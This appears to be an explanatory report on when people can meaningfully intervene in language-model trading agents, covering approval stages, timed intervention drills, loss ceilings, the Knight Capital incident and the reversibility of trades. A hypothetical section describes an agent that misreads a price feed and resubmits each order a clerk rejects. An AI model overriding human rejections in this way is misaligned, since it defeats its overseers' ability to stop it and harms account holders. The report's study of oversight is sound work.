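# When a Human Can Meaningfully Intervene in Autonomous Financial Systems

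## What financial agents do and where a person can step in

A financial agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to plan and carry out financial actions with some independence. The software around the model makes it an agent by letting it look up prices, read account balances and send orders to a broker. During 2026, a number of retail brokers opened customers' accounts to such agents. Banks and trading firms also use agents, so far mostly for work that doesn't include placing trades.

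The safety case for autonomous financial systems usually relies on a person who can approve a trade beforehand, watch it and halt it if necessary, or correct it afterwards. Whether that person can intervene effectively depends a good deal on the stage at which they step in and how much the software may do without approval.

### Fixed rules and language models

Automated trading is much older than language models. For example, a pension fund that wants to buy a million shares without driving up the price can use a volume-weighted average price algorithm. The algorithm splits the purchase into small orders and spreads them over the day in proportion to trading volume, so the fund pays close to the day's average price. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry body that writes standards for wholesale markets, describes versions in which a machine-learning model forecasts price and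 volume. In these versions, ordinary code still splits, schedules and sends the orders, and an engineer can specify in advance everything that code may do.

*Emerging Trend in GenAI* (Ruppert), an overview from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, describes agents as systems that plan and act towards a goal without predefined rules. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier systems more by how much they automate than by how clever the model is. Earlier systems automated one rule or one prediction, whereas an agent may carry a task from gathering information through to execution. In practice the boundary is blurry, and FMSB warns against drawing it too rigidly. A program that uses machine learning to choose between trading venues, for example, falls somewhere in the middle.

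The difference matters for human intervention because people never approved each order from a conventional algorithm either. They tested the rule, capped its orders and watched the results, which worked partly because the rule stayed the same until someone at the firm changed it. An agent's behaviour can also change when the outside company that hosts its language model updates the model. In a lending example from Han (2026), *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, a routine model update moved one applicant's credit score by 0.0092, which was enough to cross the approval threshold. An auditor who had only the updated model could no longer reproduce the original refusal. A trading agent on a hosted model can change in the same way, so its supervisor may be relying on knowledge of how an earlier version behaved.

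### The life of an order

*Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) quotes an instruction from a demonstration of the US broker Robinhood's agents: "Buy $200 of Ford stock." The customer has already chosen the company, the amount and whether to buy or sell, so the agent has little left to get wrong. A person first acts when writing the instruction, and with a request this narrow, that may be the only point where human action matters.

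Other instructions leave far more open. Robinhood plans a feature named Loops, which turns a strategy into a standing instruction, such as checking the market every morning and trading when certain conditions hold. A trade may then happen weeks after the customer's last deliberate act. Such an instruction works as a standing mandate, or advance permission for a class of actions within stated limits. Its quality depends on how well the customer foresaw the cases it would cover.

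The agent then decides what to do. Gong divides a financial agent into four layers: data perception, reasoning, strategy generation, and execution with control. For the Ford order, the software fetches the share price and the cash balance, the model interprets the request, the agent forms a plan to buy now at the market price, and the last layer prepares to carry it out. A person can intervene here only if the product displays the plan and waits before executing it.

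In larger systems, several agents share the work, and one agent's output becomes the next one's input, a step Han calls a handoff. If a research agent misreads a company's earnings, the trading agent and anyone reviewing the final plan receive the wrong number as fact. Han also points out that the arrangement of the agents acts as a hidden layer of policy, because changing their order or inputs can change the trades even when the model stays the same. A reviewer who sees only the proposed trade can't see the handoffs or the arrangement that produced it.

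The agent then turns the plan into an order, a short structured message that gives the ticker, whether to buy or sell, the amount and perhaps a price limit. Most retail brokers receive it through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a broker set up its trading functions once for use with whichever model a customer prefers. A person normally approves the order at this stage. *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that every agent order at Interactive Brokers goes to a review tab and waits for the client. The client can refuse the order at this point and lose nothing but the trade, which is no longer possible once the order fills.

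After an order is approved and before it reaches the market, software outside the language model should enforce hard limits, which are caps on orders, positions or losses. FMSB lists maximum order sizes, position limits and price collars, which block orders too far from the current price. No person acts at this stage, since the limits were chosen earlier, perhaps months earlier.

The next stage is execution. A $200 market order in a heavily traded share fills in a fraction of a second, too quickly for a person to intervene. An order with a price limit may wait for hours, and the customer can cancel it until it fills. Once an order has filled, the usual remedy is a second trade in the opposite direction, at whatever the price is by then.

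Settlement, the exchange of cash and shares, comes last, one business day after the trade for US shares. The customer cannot use that delay to back out, because the trade binds both sides from execution. Chmiel reports that none of the ten broker launches in the first half of 2026 lets an agent deposit, withdraw or move client money, so a bad trade leaves the customer with the wrong holding and any loss on it, but the assets stay in the account.

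### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's position relative to a loop, the repeating cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. When a human is in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. When a human is on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. When a human is out of the loop, a person sets the terms beforehand and sees the results afterwards, but takes no part in between.

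Han sorts agents into four levels by how much authority people give the software. The trading and wealth-management examples below are Han's. This report adds the last column to show the person's place in the loop.

| Level of authority | Trading | Wealth management | The person's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieves market data | Surfaces information | Decides and places the order |
| Recommend | Proposes trades | Recommends an allocation | Decides and places the order |
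| Act with approval | Submits approved orders | Carries out an approved rebalance | In the loop |
| Act autonomously | Executes and adapts | Rebalances on its own | On the loop, or out of it |

When an agent assists, recommends or acts with approval, no trade happens if the person does nothing. The most important change comes in the bottom row, where the agent acts autonomously and the trade goes ahead unless a person stops it, so inattention can let a bad trade through.

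One product can span several levels of human oversight. Robinhood's agents ask the customer to approve each trade by default, but the customer can turn off this requirement at any time. A product's label also doesn't determine the person's role in practice. Robinhood (2026) advertises that a Loop can run overnight and "look for opportunities while you sleep", and that the customer can turn it off at any time. The customer is nominally on the loop because they can stop it, but they are out of the loop while they sleep.

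Regulators and academics expect systems in the middle of this range to become common first. The Mills Review, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in July 2026, describes a shift from people running AI tools themselves to people setting limits and checking the results, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*. The review also forecasts that few parts of finance will become fully autonomous. Gong predicts "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working as supervised assistants and as tightly constrained execution modules.

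### Portfolio trading and spot trading

How much time a person has to step in also depends on the kind of trading. Portfolio trading brings a set of holdings to target weights, usually over days or longer. Say a customer wants 60% of a $100,000 account in a share fund and 40% in a bond fund, and a rally has moved the split to 66% and 34%. The agent sells $6,000 of the share fund and buys $6,000 of the bond fund. If the customer approves this on Thursday instead of Tuesday, the account stays somewhat overweight in shares for two more days, which seldom does serious harm.

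Spot trading means buying or selling a single asset for immediate delivery, often on a short-lived price signal. For example, an agent might read a headline about the cryptocurrency ether, predict that the price will rise within minutes and immediately buy $5,000 worth. Traders describe such a signal by its half-life, the time it takes for its expected profit to fall by half. If the half-life is two minutes, a ten-minute approval leaves about 3% of the expected profit, too little to justify the trade. The portfolio customer loses almost nothing by waiting for the same review.

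### How many people and firms use agents

Retail use grew from almost nothing to a recognisable market between January and June 2026. In that time, according to Chmiel, at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors connected agents to live client accounts. Some let the agent only read the account, some let it draft orders for the client to approve, and some let it trade on its own in a separate sub-account. Interactive Brokers, which required clients to approve orders, connected its 4.75 million customer accounts on 1 June.

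Robinhood has published the most detailed figures. By 29 September, more than 150,000 of its customers had opened agentic accounts, about half a percent of the roughly 29 million to whom it was then offering agents in its app. A month later, its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told analysts that these accounts held over $250 million, according to the Chinese-language transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That was around 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the whole platform, and an average of less than $1,700 across 150,000 accounts. People seem to be trying agents with sums they can afford to lose, though Tenev also said that the adoption curves were getting steeper.

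Robinhood also reports that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts describes these uses as agents "transacting", which is a large overstatement because a tool use can be as minor as looking up a price.

The broadest recent evidence on firms comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 52% were at least piloting agentic AI, defined as systems that pursue a goal through several steps they choose themselves, and that 23% had gone beyond the pilot stage. Financial technology companies were ahead of traditional institutions, 57% to 45%. Firms volunteered for the survey and rated themselves, and smaller ones were over-represented, so the totals probably give too much weight to keen adopters.

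Few of these agents trade. In the Cambridge survey, about 40% of financial technology companies and 42% of traditional firms were piloting or using AI of any kind in trading and portfolio work, and agents can account for only part of that. As of February 2026, FMSB's practitioners knew of no wholesale firms using generative AI in direct trading. According to Ruppert, FINRA's member firms are beginning to explore trade execution agents, among other types.

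CIO Dive cites a higher figure from a Cloud Security Alliance report of June 2026, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those had given them autonomy. Sisodia's *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) restates the main results of an older, much-quoted survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which the Bank of England ran with the FCA: 75% of firms used AI, 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, and 2% were fully autonomous. The difference between the 93% and the 2% doesn't measure growth, because the first is a share of firms with agents and the second is a share of AI uses. The 2% is also a historical figure that predates the entire retail wave. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* notes that the Bank and the FCA have a new survey under way.

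Oddly, the figures together show that private customers with a phone give language models access to live orders, while professional firms mostly withhold it despite having risk departments and trading desks.

### When an intervention is meaningful

An intervention is meaningful if a person notices a problem, understands it, has the authority to act, has the means to do so, and acts while this can still change the outcome. All five conditions must hold, so a person's presence in the process is little evidence that they can intervene meaningfully. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only 59% of the time. That figure is too low because failures tend to cluster (a tired reviewer both notices less and understands less), but the five conditions still can't hold together more often than the least reliable one holds.

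A firm can put a human in the loop and still miss every point where a person could usefully step in. Suppose a firm's agent sells a cryptocurrency holding overnight in forty small orders, each of which waits for a duty clerk to press a button. The agent has misread a price feed and is selling far more than the strategy calls for.

The clerk's screen shows one order at a time and no running total, and each order looks ordinary, so the clerk does not notice anything wrong. The model's fluent explanation appears beside each order, but the clerk has never worked on the strategy and cannot tell that the premise is false. Under the firm's procedures, the clerk can refuse an order for a clerical error, such as a wrong account number, but only the head of the desk, who is asleep, can decide questions about the strategy. The reject button removes a single order, and the agent submits it again a minute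 later. The clerk has no kill switch, which would cancel open orders and block new ones at once. By the time the head of the desk answers the phone, thirty-one orders have filled and the price has dropped. The firm's records will show forty orders, with a human decision on every one that went through.

Han calls this sort of approval "performative". Han is writing about auditors, who decide after the event and cannot follow the agent's reasoning or reproduce what it did, so their oversight becomes a liability instead of a control. The argument should apply at least as strongly to someone who approves beforehand, because the clerk has only a paragraph to read and a queue to clear, while an auditor has weeks and a file.

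### The assumption and Breeden's objection

According to FMSB, "oversight and intervention ultimately rest with human traders", whatever the mix of manual and automated controls around a trading system. Most current safety cases rely on this assumption. It is probably accurate for wholesale trading in early 2026, though it comes from discussions with the industry body's own members, who have an interest in showing that existing controls suffice.

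In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that existing regulatory frameworks had not been built with autonomous agents in mind. She said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026). More sophisticated governance and accountability might be needed, she said, possibly including guardrails that could limit or stop trading across a whole market.

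Breeden cites FMSB's review as showing that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and adds that in payments, agents mainly recommend while people still execute. Breeden's objection is about where things are heading. Breeden notes that the length of software task the latest models can complete was doubling roughly every seven months in 2019 and about every four months by 2024, and expects the financial system to work more autonomously, at greater scale and speed.

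The speech gives no figures on human review, but Robinhood's figures allow a rough check. Thirty million tool uses a day across 150,000 accounts is about 200 per account. At ten seconds each, a customer who approved every one would spend over half an hour a day on approvals, mostly for price lookups. So if "all agent actions" means every step an agent takes, Breeden is plainly right. But orders must be a small fraction of those 200 steps, and a customer whose agent rebalances once a month can read every order carefully. The objection is strongest for agents that trade often and on short-lived signals.

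If a person can't approve every action, someone has to choose which actions need approval. Sisodia proposes choosing by how serious and reversible a mistake would be and how strong the independent checks are. Software may act within limits where a mistake would be small, reversible and easy to catch. Where the stakes are high, a person must sign off even if the checks are good. Where the stakes are high and the checks are weak, people make the decision entirely. Sisodia presents this as a synthesis of other people's evidence, and no one has yet tested it on trading agents. Still, it gives a firm a way to decide how much human involvement each action needs, rather than only whether to involve people at all.

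As models grow more complex, FMSB expects efforts to explain their inner workings to reach practical limits, and it recommends focusing on monitoring their outputs and on independent controls sized to the risk. On that view, a human trader who intervenes already has limits in place, a screen showing the model's outputs, and colleagues on the desk. A retail customer whose agent trades overnight has full authority over the account and can switch the agent off by phone, but while asleep has neither notice of a problem nor time to act.

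## Measuring whether there is time to intervene

The time to intervene runs from an agent's first harmful action until a person's response takes effect. If an agent starts buying the wrong fund at 11 p.m. and the customer wakes at 7 a.m., the time to intervene is at least eight hours, no matter how fast the app's off switch works. Whether eight hours is too long depends on how much the agent can lose in that time.

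### The five parts

To intervene, a person has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the action then has to take effect. A firm can time all five steps in a drill by planting a fault in a test copy of the agent without warning the people on duty, then comparing the timestamps. The times below come from an invented drill in which the agent sends its first wrong order at 14:00.

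| Part | Ends when | Where to find the time | Time in the drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | A person opens the alert or spots the orders | Order log and alert log | 3 min 30 s |
| Understanding | The person can say which system is at fault | A one-line note from the person, which someone checks later | 4 min 30 s |
| Deciding | Someone with authority chooses to stop the agent | Chat or phone record | 2 min |
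| Acting | The person presses the kill switch | Log of the control | 40 s |
| Taking effect | The last open order fills or the broker confirms its cancellation | Broker's records | 5 s |

The total is 10 minutes 45 seconds, of which pressing the switch and waiting for it to work take only 45 seconds. A firm that tests only the switch would conclude that it can stop the agent in under a minute.

Response time has to be measured from the first wrong order. The alert has a convenient timestamp, but starting there leaves out the time the monitoring software took to raise it. The measurement has to end when the response has fully taken effect. If a switch turns the agent off but leaves its open orders in the market, the response is incomplete because those orders can still fill.

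The slowest few drills are also a better guide than the average, because the purpose is to know how bad things can get. In some drills nobody will notice the fault, and a firm that leaves those runs out will make its response look faster than it is. Some drills should take place at night or during a holiday.

### How much the agent can lose before the stop

With a time to intervene in hand, a firm can put a ceiling on the loss:

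loss before the stop ≤ the smaller of (r × T) and H

Here r is the fastest rate at which the agent can lose money, T is the time to intervene and H is any hard limit on loss. Suppose the agent in the drill can lose at most $2,000 a minute. Over 10 minutes 45 seconds it can lose up to $21,500. If software outside the language model stops all losses at $15,000, a person can lower the maximum loss further only by intervening within 7 minutes 30 seconds.

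The formula is perhaps more useful for working backwards from the loss a firm can bear to the time it has to intervene. A firm that can bear a loss of $10,000 from this agent needs a person who can stop it within five minutes, and the drill shows that it doesn't have one. It can have its people respond faster, slow the agent down or set a lower hard limit. For a retail customer who trades without borrowing and only buys shares, the account balance is itself a hard limit. The average agentic account at Robinhood holds little, so that limit is low on average.

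A price jump is one of two things that can break the ceiling. Suppose the agent holds 1,000 shares at $50, and a rule sells them once the loss reaches $2,000, which happens at $48. The company publishes bad results overnight and the shares open at $40. Nobody traded at $48, so the rule sells at $40 and the loss is $10,000. Neither r nor H describes this case, because the loss arrived all at once and the limit could react only afterwards. A cap on position size is more reliable, since software can check it before an order goes out. The ceiling is then the largest permitted position times the firm's guess at the worst plausible jump.

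The other problem is that a kill switch stops orders but leaves the shares the agent has already bought in the account, where their price may keep falling. The formula only covers losses up to the stop, so to get the total loss, a firm has to add whatever the remaining positions lose until someone closes them, plus the cost of closing them.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US trading firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One morning in 2012, its software traded by mistake for roughly 45 minutes. The software did not use a language model, but few failures to stop trading software have left such a detailed public record. Most of that record is in a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

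The fault lay in Knight's order router, which took a large "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until the parent was filled. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers so that customers could use a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The missed server still held a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so any order carrying that flag set off Power Peg on the missed server.

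Power Peg originally had a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. On 1 August the function therefore kept sending child orders after the parent orders were full. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were full, but it didn't pass this on to the router. The router turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares.

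Warnings began at 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened. An internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 automatic e-mails that referred to the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff did see a large position building up in an account that Knight used for, among other things, trades its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen gave no alarms and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong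 that morning.

The exchange also noticed, and its chief executive said it contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening, according to Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. According to a press account reposted on Slashdot and based on unnamed sources, the exchange called at about 9:35 and had to call several times before it decided to shut the firm off.

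Detection, then, took a few minutes at most. Knight's technology staff spent the rest of the time trying to understand the fault while the router went on trading. One attempted repair made things worse, because they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly and Power Peg started up on those as well. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, and that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies if losses passed a limit, but it had no equivalent for the router.

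Stopping a system takes much less understanding than repairing it. By about 9:35, people at Knight had good reason to think the firm was sending orders it shouldn't. That justified disconnecting but wasn't enough to fix the code. Disconnecting would have held up genuine customer orders at one of the largest firms in the market, which may be why nobody wanted to do it on suspicion alone. A firm can settle this beforehand by listing the signs that allow a named person to stop trading without knowing the cause. Understanding and deciding then require only checking whether those signs are present.

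### What a stop after five minutes would have saved

The day after the incident, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had traded out of its entire position at a pre-tax loss of about $440 million. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported that the firm's figure had risen to $461.1 million by October. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, a $460 million loss is $10.2 million a minute, close to the "$10 million a minute" in the opening of *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012). At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million, saving about $410 million.

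This straight-line estimate is rough and probably overstates the five-minute loss. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues cite an analysis of New York Stock Exchange trading that morning, which found that volume was 12% above the previous week's average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. The gap peaked at 9:58, when volume was six times greater. These figures cover every firm's trading in every stock, so they track Knight's orders only loosely, but they suggest that most of the loss came well after the first five minutes.

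Dividing the loss by the minutes also has a deeper problem, because a good part of the $460 million was the cost of getting out of the positions Knight had built up. When the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others short, meaning without owning them. Popper notes that the losses seem to have come when Knight sold the overpriced shares back into the market. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount. The full $460 million was about 7% of the two positions together.

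Closing a smaller position would have cost Knight less per share as well as in total, because its own buying and selling had moved the prices. If the cost per share grows in proportion to the size of the position, the total cost grows with the square of that size. Five minutes is a ninth of 45, so a stop at that point would have left one eighty-first of the loss, or about $6 million. This assumption is no more certain than the linear one. The two calculations put the loss after a five-minute stop between several million dollars and about $50 million. At either figure, Knight would have avoided the emergency that followed, when it had to find new financing within days. The minute-by-minute figure leaves out a $143 million charge in Knight's October results for damage to its brand and competitive position.

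### Human reactions and market speeds

Knight's staff were slow, but even a very quick person is slow compared with a market. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, cite an estimate that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that the king is in checkmate. They also note that in many activities, people need at least about one second to notice a signal and physically respond.

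They then searched for price swings faster than that in a record of US stock prices from 2006 to 2011 that was accurate to the millisecond. A swing counted if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and by more than 0.8% in total, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such swings, a dozen or more per trading day. Very short swings were the most common, and those lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds outnumbered those lasting 900 to 1,000 milliseconds by about ten to one.

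The distribution of swing sizes also changed at around human reaction time. The sizes of swings lasting over a second followed a power law, in which large moves are rarer than small ones by a regular ratio. Researchers usually find this pattern in price movements over longer periods. It broke down when the sample included swings shorter than about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 for rises. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as the point where people stop participating and machines alone set the price. In their model, fast programs must be simple, so many of them use the same few strategies and push the price in the same direction at once.

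That explanation is open to doubt, since the data don't show who was trading. The paper says that choosing between explanations may require data on the identity of the trades. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) applied nearly the same definition to 100 heavily traded US stocks and counted 526 swings in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 swings, 492 fell on a single day, 28 January, during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet on falling prices had to buy shares back quickly. The 2025 paper gives thin trading as the main cause of the swings. When few orders are waiting in the market, an ordinary purchase or sale can move the price a long way, whether a person or a program sent it. Most swings came just after the start or the end of the main trading day, when orders are sparse.

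The cause hardly matters to someone overseeing an agent, because the swing ends before a person can respond. The later study is still relevant to the loss ceiling, because it found that a single change in the quoted price exceeded 0.5% in roughly 40% to 60% of the swings, depending on the year and direction. Prices in these episodes often jump instead of sliding, so a stop-loss order may have no intermediate price at which to sell. Waiting for the price to recover isn't reliable either, because although a few prices recovered after one trade, most stayed near the extreme at first.

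Not every overseer needs to react in under a second. A 0.8% swing costs someone with $5,000 in shares $40. Such swings become dangerous when an agent trades with borrowed money or responds to each one with another order. The 650-millisecond figure is for an expert who is already watching the board. A duty clerk who has to hear an alarm, open a screen and read it will need minutes, as the drill above assumes.

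### Why a slow agent doesn't give its overseer time

Agents built on language models are far slower than conventional trading software. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compares the typical delays of several trading styles with the delay of TradingAgents, a popular open-source framework in which language models take the roles of analysts, researchers and risk managers and debate before each trade.

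| Trading style or system | Typical delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | Under 0.0001 seconds | Earlier literature |
| Algorithmic trading | Under 0.1 seconds | Earlier literature |
| Trading within the day | About 1 second | Earlier literature |
| Daily trading, or holding for several days | About 10 seconds | Earlier literature |
| TradingAgents | Over 240 seconds | Median of five complete runs |

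The figure for TradingAgents is a lower bound, because Wang and Saxena ran it with the smallest model it supports and the shortest reasoning. The other figures come from different publications, so only the orders of magnitude are worth comparing. Even so, a high-frequency program could react more than two million times while TradingAgents reaches one decision.

Unless the product displays the agent's plan as it forms, the overseer sees nothing until the agent sends the order, so the time to intervene starts only then. Without that display, the overseer of an agent that takes four minutes to send a market order that fills almost at once has no more time to intervene than the overseer of a fast agent.

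The size of the order matters more than the speed of thinking. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, each agent sold its whole position in one order, so any mistake was complete before anyone could see it. If the same agent had sold a tenth of the position per decision, its overseer would have had about four minutes after the first sale to prevent the other nine. A useful test measures how much of the possible loss is already certain when a person can first see something wrong. If nearly all of it is, responding a few seconds faster won't help.

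A mistake at Citigroup in May 2022 shows how much pacing can limit the damage from an error. A trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but, through a typing error, created one worth $444 billion. According to the FCA, which later fined the firm £27.8 million, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the remaining $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. Unlike Knight's router, this algorithm was scheduled to sell the order in portions over the rest of the day. The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, less than 1% of what had reached the algorithm.

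Slow thinking can make matters worse, because an agent that takes four minutes to decide is acting on prices that are four minutes old. If the firm relies on the same agent to notice trouble and stop, it will also stop at least four minutes late.

The final table sorts systems by the time between the first harmful order a person could see and the point when most of the loss has happened. It assumes the person is awake, has authority to act and has a working kill switch.

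| Time available | Example | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Microseconds | A high-frequency program reacts to a price | Nothing while it happens. The person can set limits beforehand and study the records afterwards. |
| Seconds | A price swings by 1% in a thin market, or an agent sells everything in one order | Press a kill switch if already watching, with no time to find out what is wrong. This is too little to rely on. |
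| Minutes | A faulty router builds up a position, as at Knight | Read an alert, check it against signs agreed in advance and stop all trading. Finding the cause will usually take longer. |
| Hours | An algorithm works through a large order over the day | Cancel the unsold part, phone the head of the desk, trace the fault and plan how to close what is left. |
| Days | An agent proposes bringing a portfolio back to its target weights | Read every trade, compare it with the target, ask for advice, and change or refuse the plan. |

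## Finding out what can still be undone

A kill switch prevents an agent from making new trades but doesn't reverse the ones it has already made. By the time a person responds, some of the agent's actions will be easy to undo, some will cost money to reverse and some will be permanent. Gong (2026) notes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a trading signal can be wrong without moving any assets, whereas a payment instruction or a signature from a crypto wallet changes who owes or owns what.

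### Who can reverse an action, and until when

| What the agent has done | Who can reverse it | Until when | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared an order | The customer or a reviewer | The software sends it | Refusing the order |
| Placed an order that is waiting in the market | The customer or the broker | The order fills | A cancellation, which may arrive too late |
| Made a trade at a badly wrong price | The exchange, if the broker asks | Usually 30 minutes after the trade | A ruling that the trade was clearly erroneous |
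| Made any other trade, settled or not | The customer | The customer no longer holds the position | A second trade in the opposite direction, at the current price |
| Paid by card | The card issuer | Often 60 days or more | A dispute on grounds the issuer accepts |
| Sent a bank transfer | The bank before the money leaves, the recipient afterwards | No fixed limit | The recipient's consent or a court order |
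| Sent a blockchain transfer | Usually only the recipient | No fixed limit | The recipient's goodwill, or a court order against someone the sender can identify |

Cancelling a waiting order may not stop all of it from filling, because the order stays live until the cancellation reaches the market. Suppose an agent has placed an order to buy 500 shares, and the customer presses cancel when 200 have filled. If another 100 fill before the request arrives, the customer ends up with 300 shares.

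A trade binds both sides once it is executed, so a longer settlement time doesn't give the customer longer to back out. Shares still take two business days to settle in the UK and EU, compared with one in the US. The UK and EU plan to move to one day in October 2027.

Payments are different because the customer may have nothing to sell. Card payments at least come with a dispute process, and US credit-card holders have 60 days from the statement to dispute a billing error. That process deals with fraud, wrong amounts and goods that never arrived, so it's a poor fit when an agent had permission to use the card and bought the wrong thing.

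Blockchain transfers have no such process. On Ethereum, which adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds, a sender can sometimes replace a waiting transfer by offering a higher fee for a new one. After the network confirms the transfer, the sender normally has to rely on the recipient to return the funds. However, the issuers of the largest dollar-linked tokens can choose to freeze them at a particular address.

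### When an exchange will cancel a trade

Exchanges can cancel obviously wrong trades, but they use this power narrowly. Nasdaq (2022) defines a trade as "clearly erroneous" when there is an obvious error in a term such as the price, the number of shares or the security. The customer can't request a cancellation, so the broker must do it in writing within 30 minutes of the trade. If the price was extreme, an official may accept a request up to 60 minutes after the trade.

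Between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m., Nasdaq won't review most trades. Price bands prevent most shares from trading too far from their recent price, so review is mainly for exceptions, such as a technical fault that lets a trade through outside the bands. Before and after those hours, the test is how far the trade's price was from a reference price, normally that of the last sale. The gap must be at least 20% for a share priced up to $25, 10% for one between $25 and $50, and 6% above that. If one event affects twenty or more securities within five minutes, the threshold is 30%, as it is in FINRA's rule.

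These tests miss the mistakes an agent seems most likely to make. Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy 10 shares and it buys 1,000. The number of shares is obviously wrong, but the trade stands if the agent paid the market price.

The 30-minute limit will matter more as trading moves into the night. *Nasdaq and NYSE Arca Are Set to Launch 23-Hour Stock Trading* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that both exchanges are due to begin trading 23 hours a day on 6 December 2026, and warns that the overnight session has its own order rules. Nasdaq will apply its cancellation rule in that session too, according to the SEC's approval order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026). If an agent pays $66 for a $60 share at 2 a.m., the price is far enough off to qualify under the thresholds for trading outside market hours, but the broker would have to file by 2:30,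 while the customer is probably asleep.

### What it costs to reverse a trade

For most trades, then, the remedy is a second trade. Its cost has three parts:

reversal cost = spread + price impact + price move since the trade

The spread is the gap between the prices at which someone can buy and sell at the same moment. Price impact is how far the customer's own orders push the price against them. The price move is how much the market price has changed between the mistaken trade and its reversal. The spread and the impact always cost money, but the price move can favor the customer, so reversing a mistake sometimes makes a profit.

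Suppose a system mistakenly buys $10,000 of a large company's shares at $100 each, when the spread is one cent. Selling the 100 shares immediately costs $1 in spread, and an order that small barely moves the price. If the share price typically moves 1.5% in a day, waiting a day adds a gain or loss of around $150.

The result is very different for a thinly traded token. Many such tokens trade against a pool, a pot of dollars and tokens run by a program on a blockchain. The program sets the price so that the number of dollars multiplied by the number of tokens stays the same after each trade, apart from fees. Suppose the pool holds $100,000 and 100,000 tokens, which makes the price $1, and charges 0.3% per trade. A customer who spends $10,000 gets 9,066 tokens at an average price of $1.10, because the purchase itself raises the price. Other traders then sell tokens into the pool until the price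 is back at $1. When the customer sells the 9,066 tokens, the price falls again and the sale brings in only $8,290. The customer has lost $1,710, even though the market price was $1 before both the purchase and the sale.

| Part of the reversal cost | Large stock | Thinly traded token |
|---|---|---|
| Spread, or pool fees | $1 | About $40 |
| Price impact | Close to zero | About $1,670 |
| Typical price move in ten minutes | $24 either way | About $130 either way |
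| Typical price move in a day | $150 either way | About $1,600 either way |

The last two rows assume that the token typically moves 20% in a day and that price moves grow with the square root of time.

Almost all of the cost of undoing the stock trade comes from waiting, so a person who checks it ten minutes later can still undo it cheaply. With the token, about a sixth of the money is gone by the time the pool's price recovers. A customer who sold back before anyone else traded would lose only about $55, but trading programs often correct a pool's price within seconds. Selling in small pieces over several days would reduce the impact but increase the customer's exposure to market moves. A large enough position in ordinary shares creates the same problem, as Knight Capital found when it had to get out of billions of dollars' worth.

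### How borrowing shortens the window

A customer can offset a trade only while the position still exists. When a customer trades with borrowed money, the broker or exchange can liquidate the position, meaning close it without asking, once losses have used up most of the customer's own stake. Leverage is the size of the position divided by that stake. If L is the leverage and m is the smallest stake the venue allows, as a share of the position's value, liquidation comes after a price fall of

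(1/L − m) / (1 − m)

A customer who puts up $1,000 at 20 times leverage controls $20,000 of a cryptocurrency. If the venue requires a stake of at least 1%, it closes the position after the price falls about 4%. The table below gives the chance of this happening during eight hours of sleep, for an asset that typically moves 4% a day.

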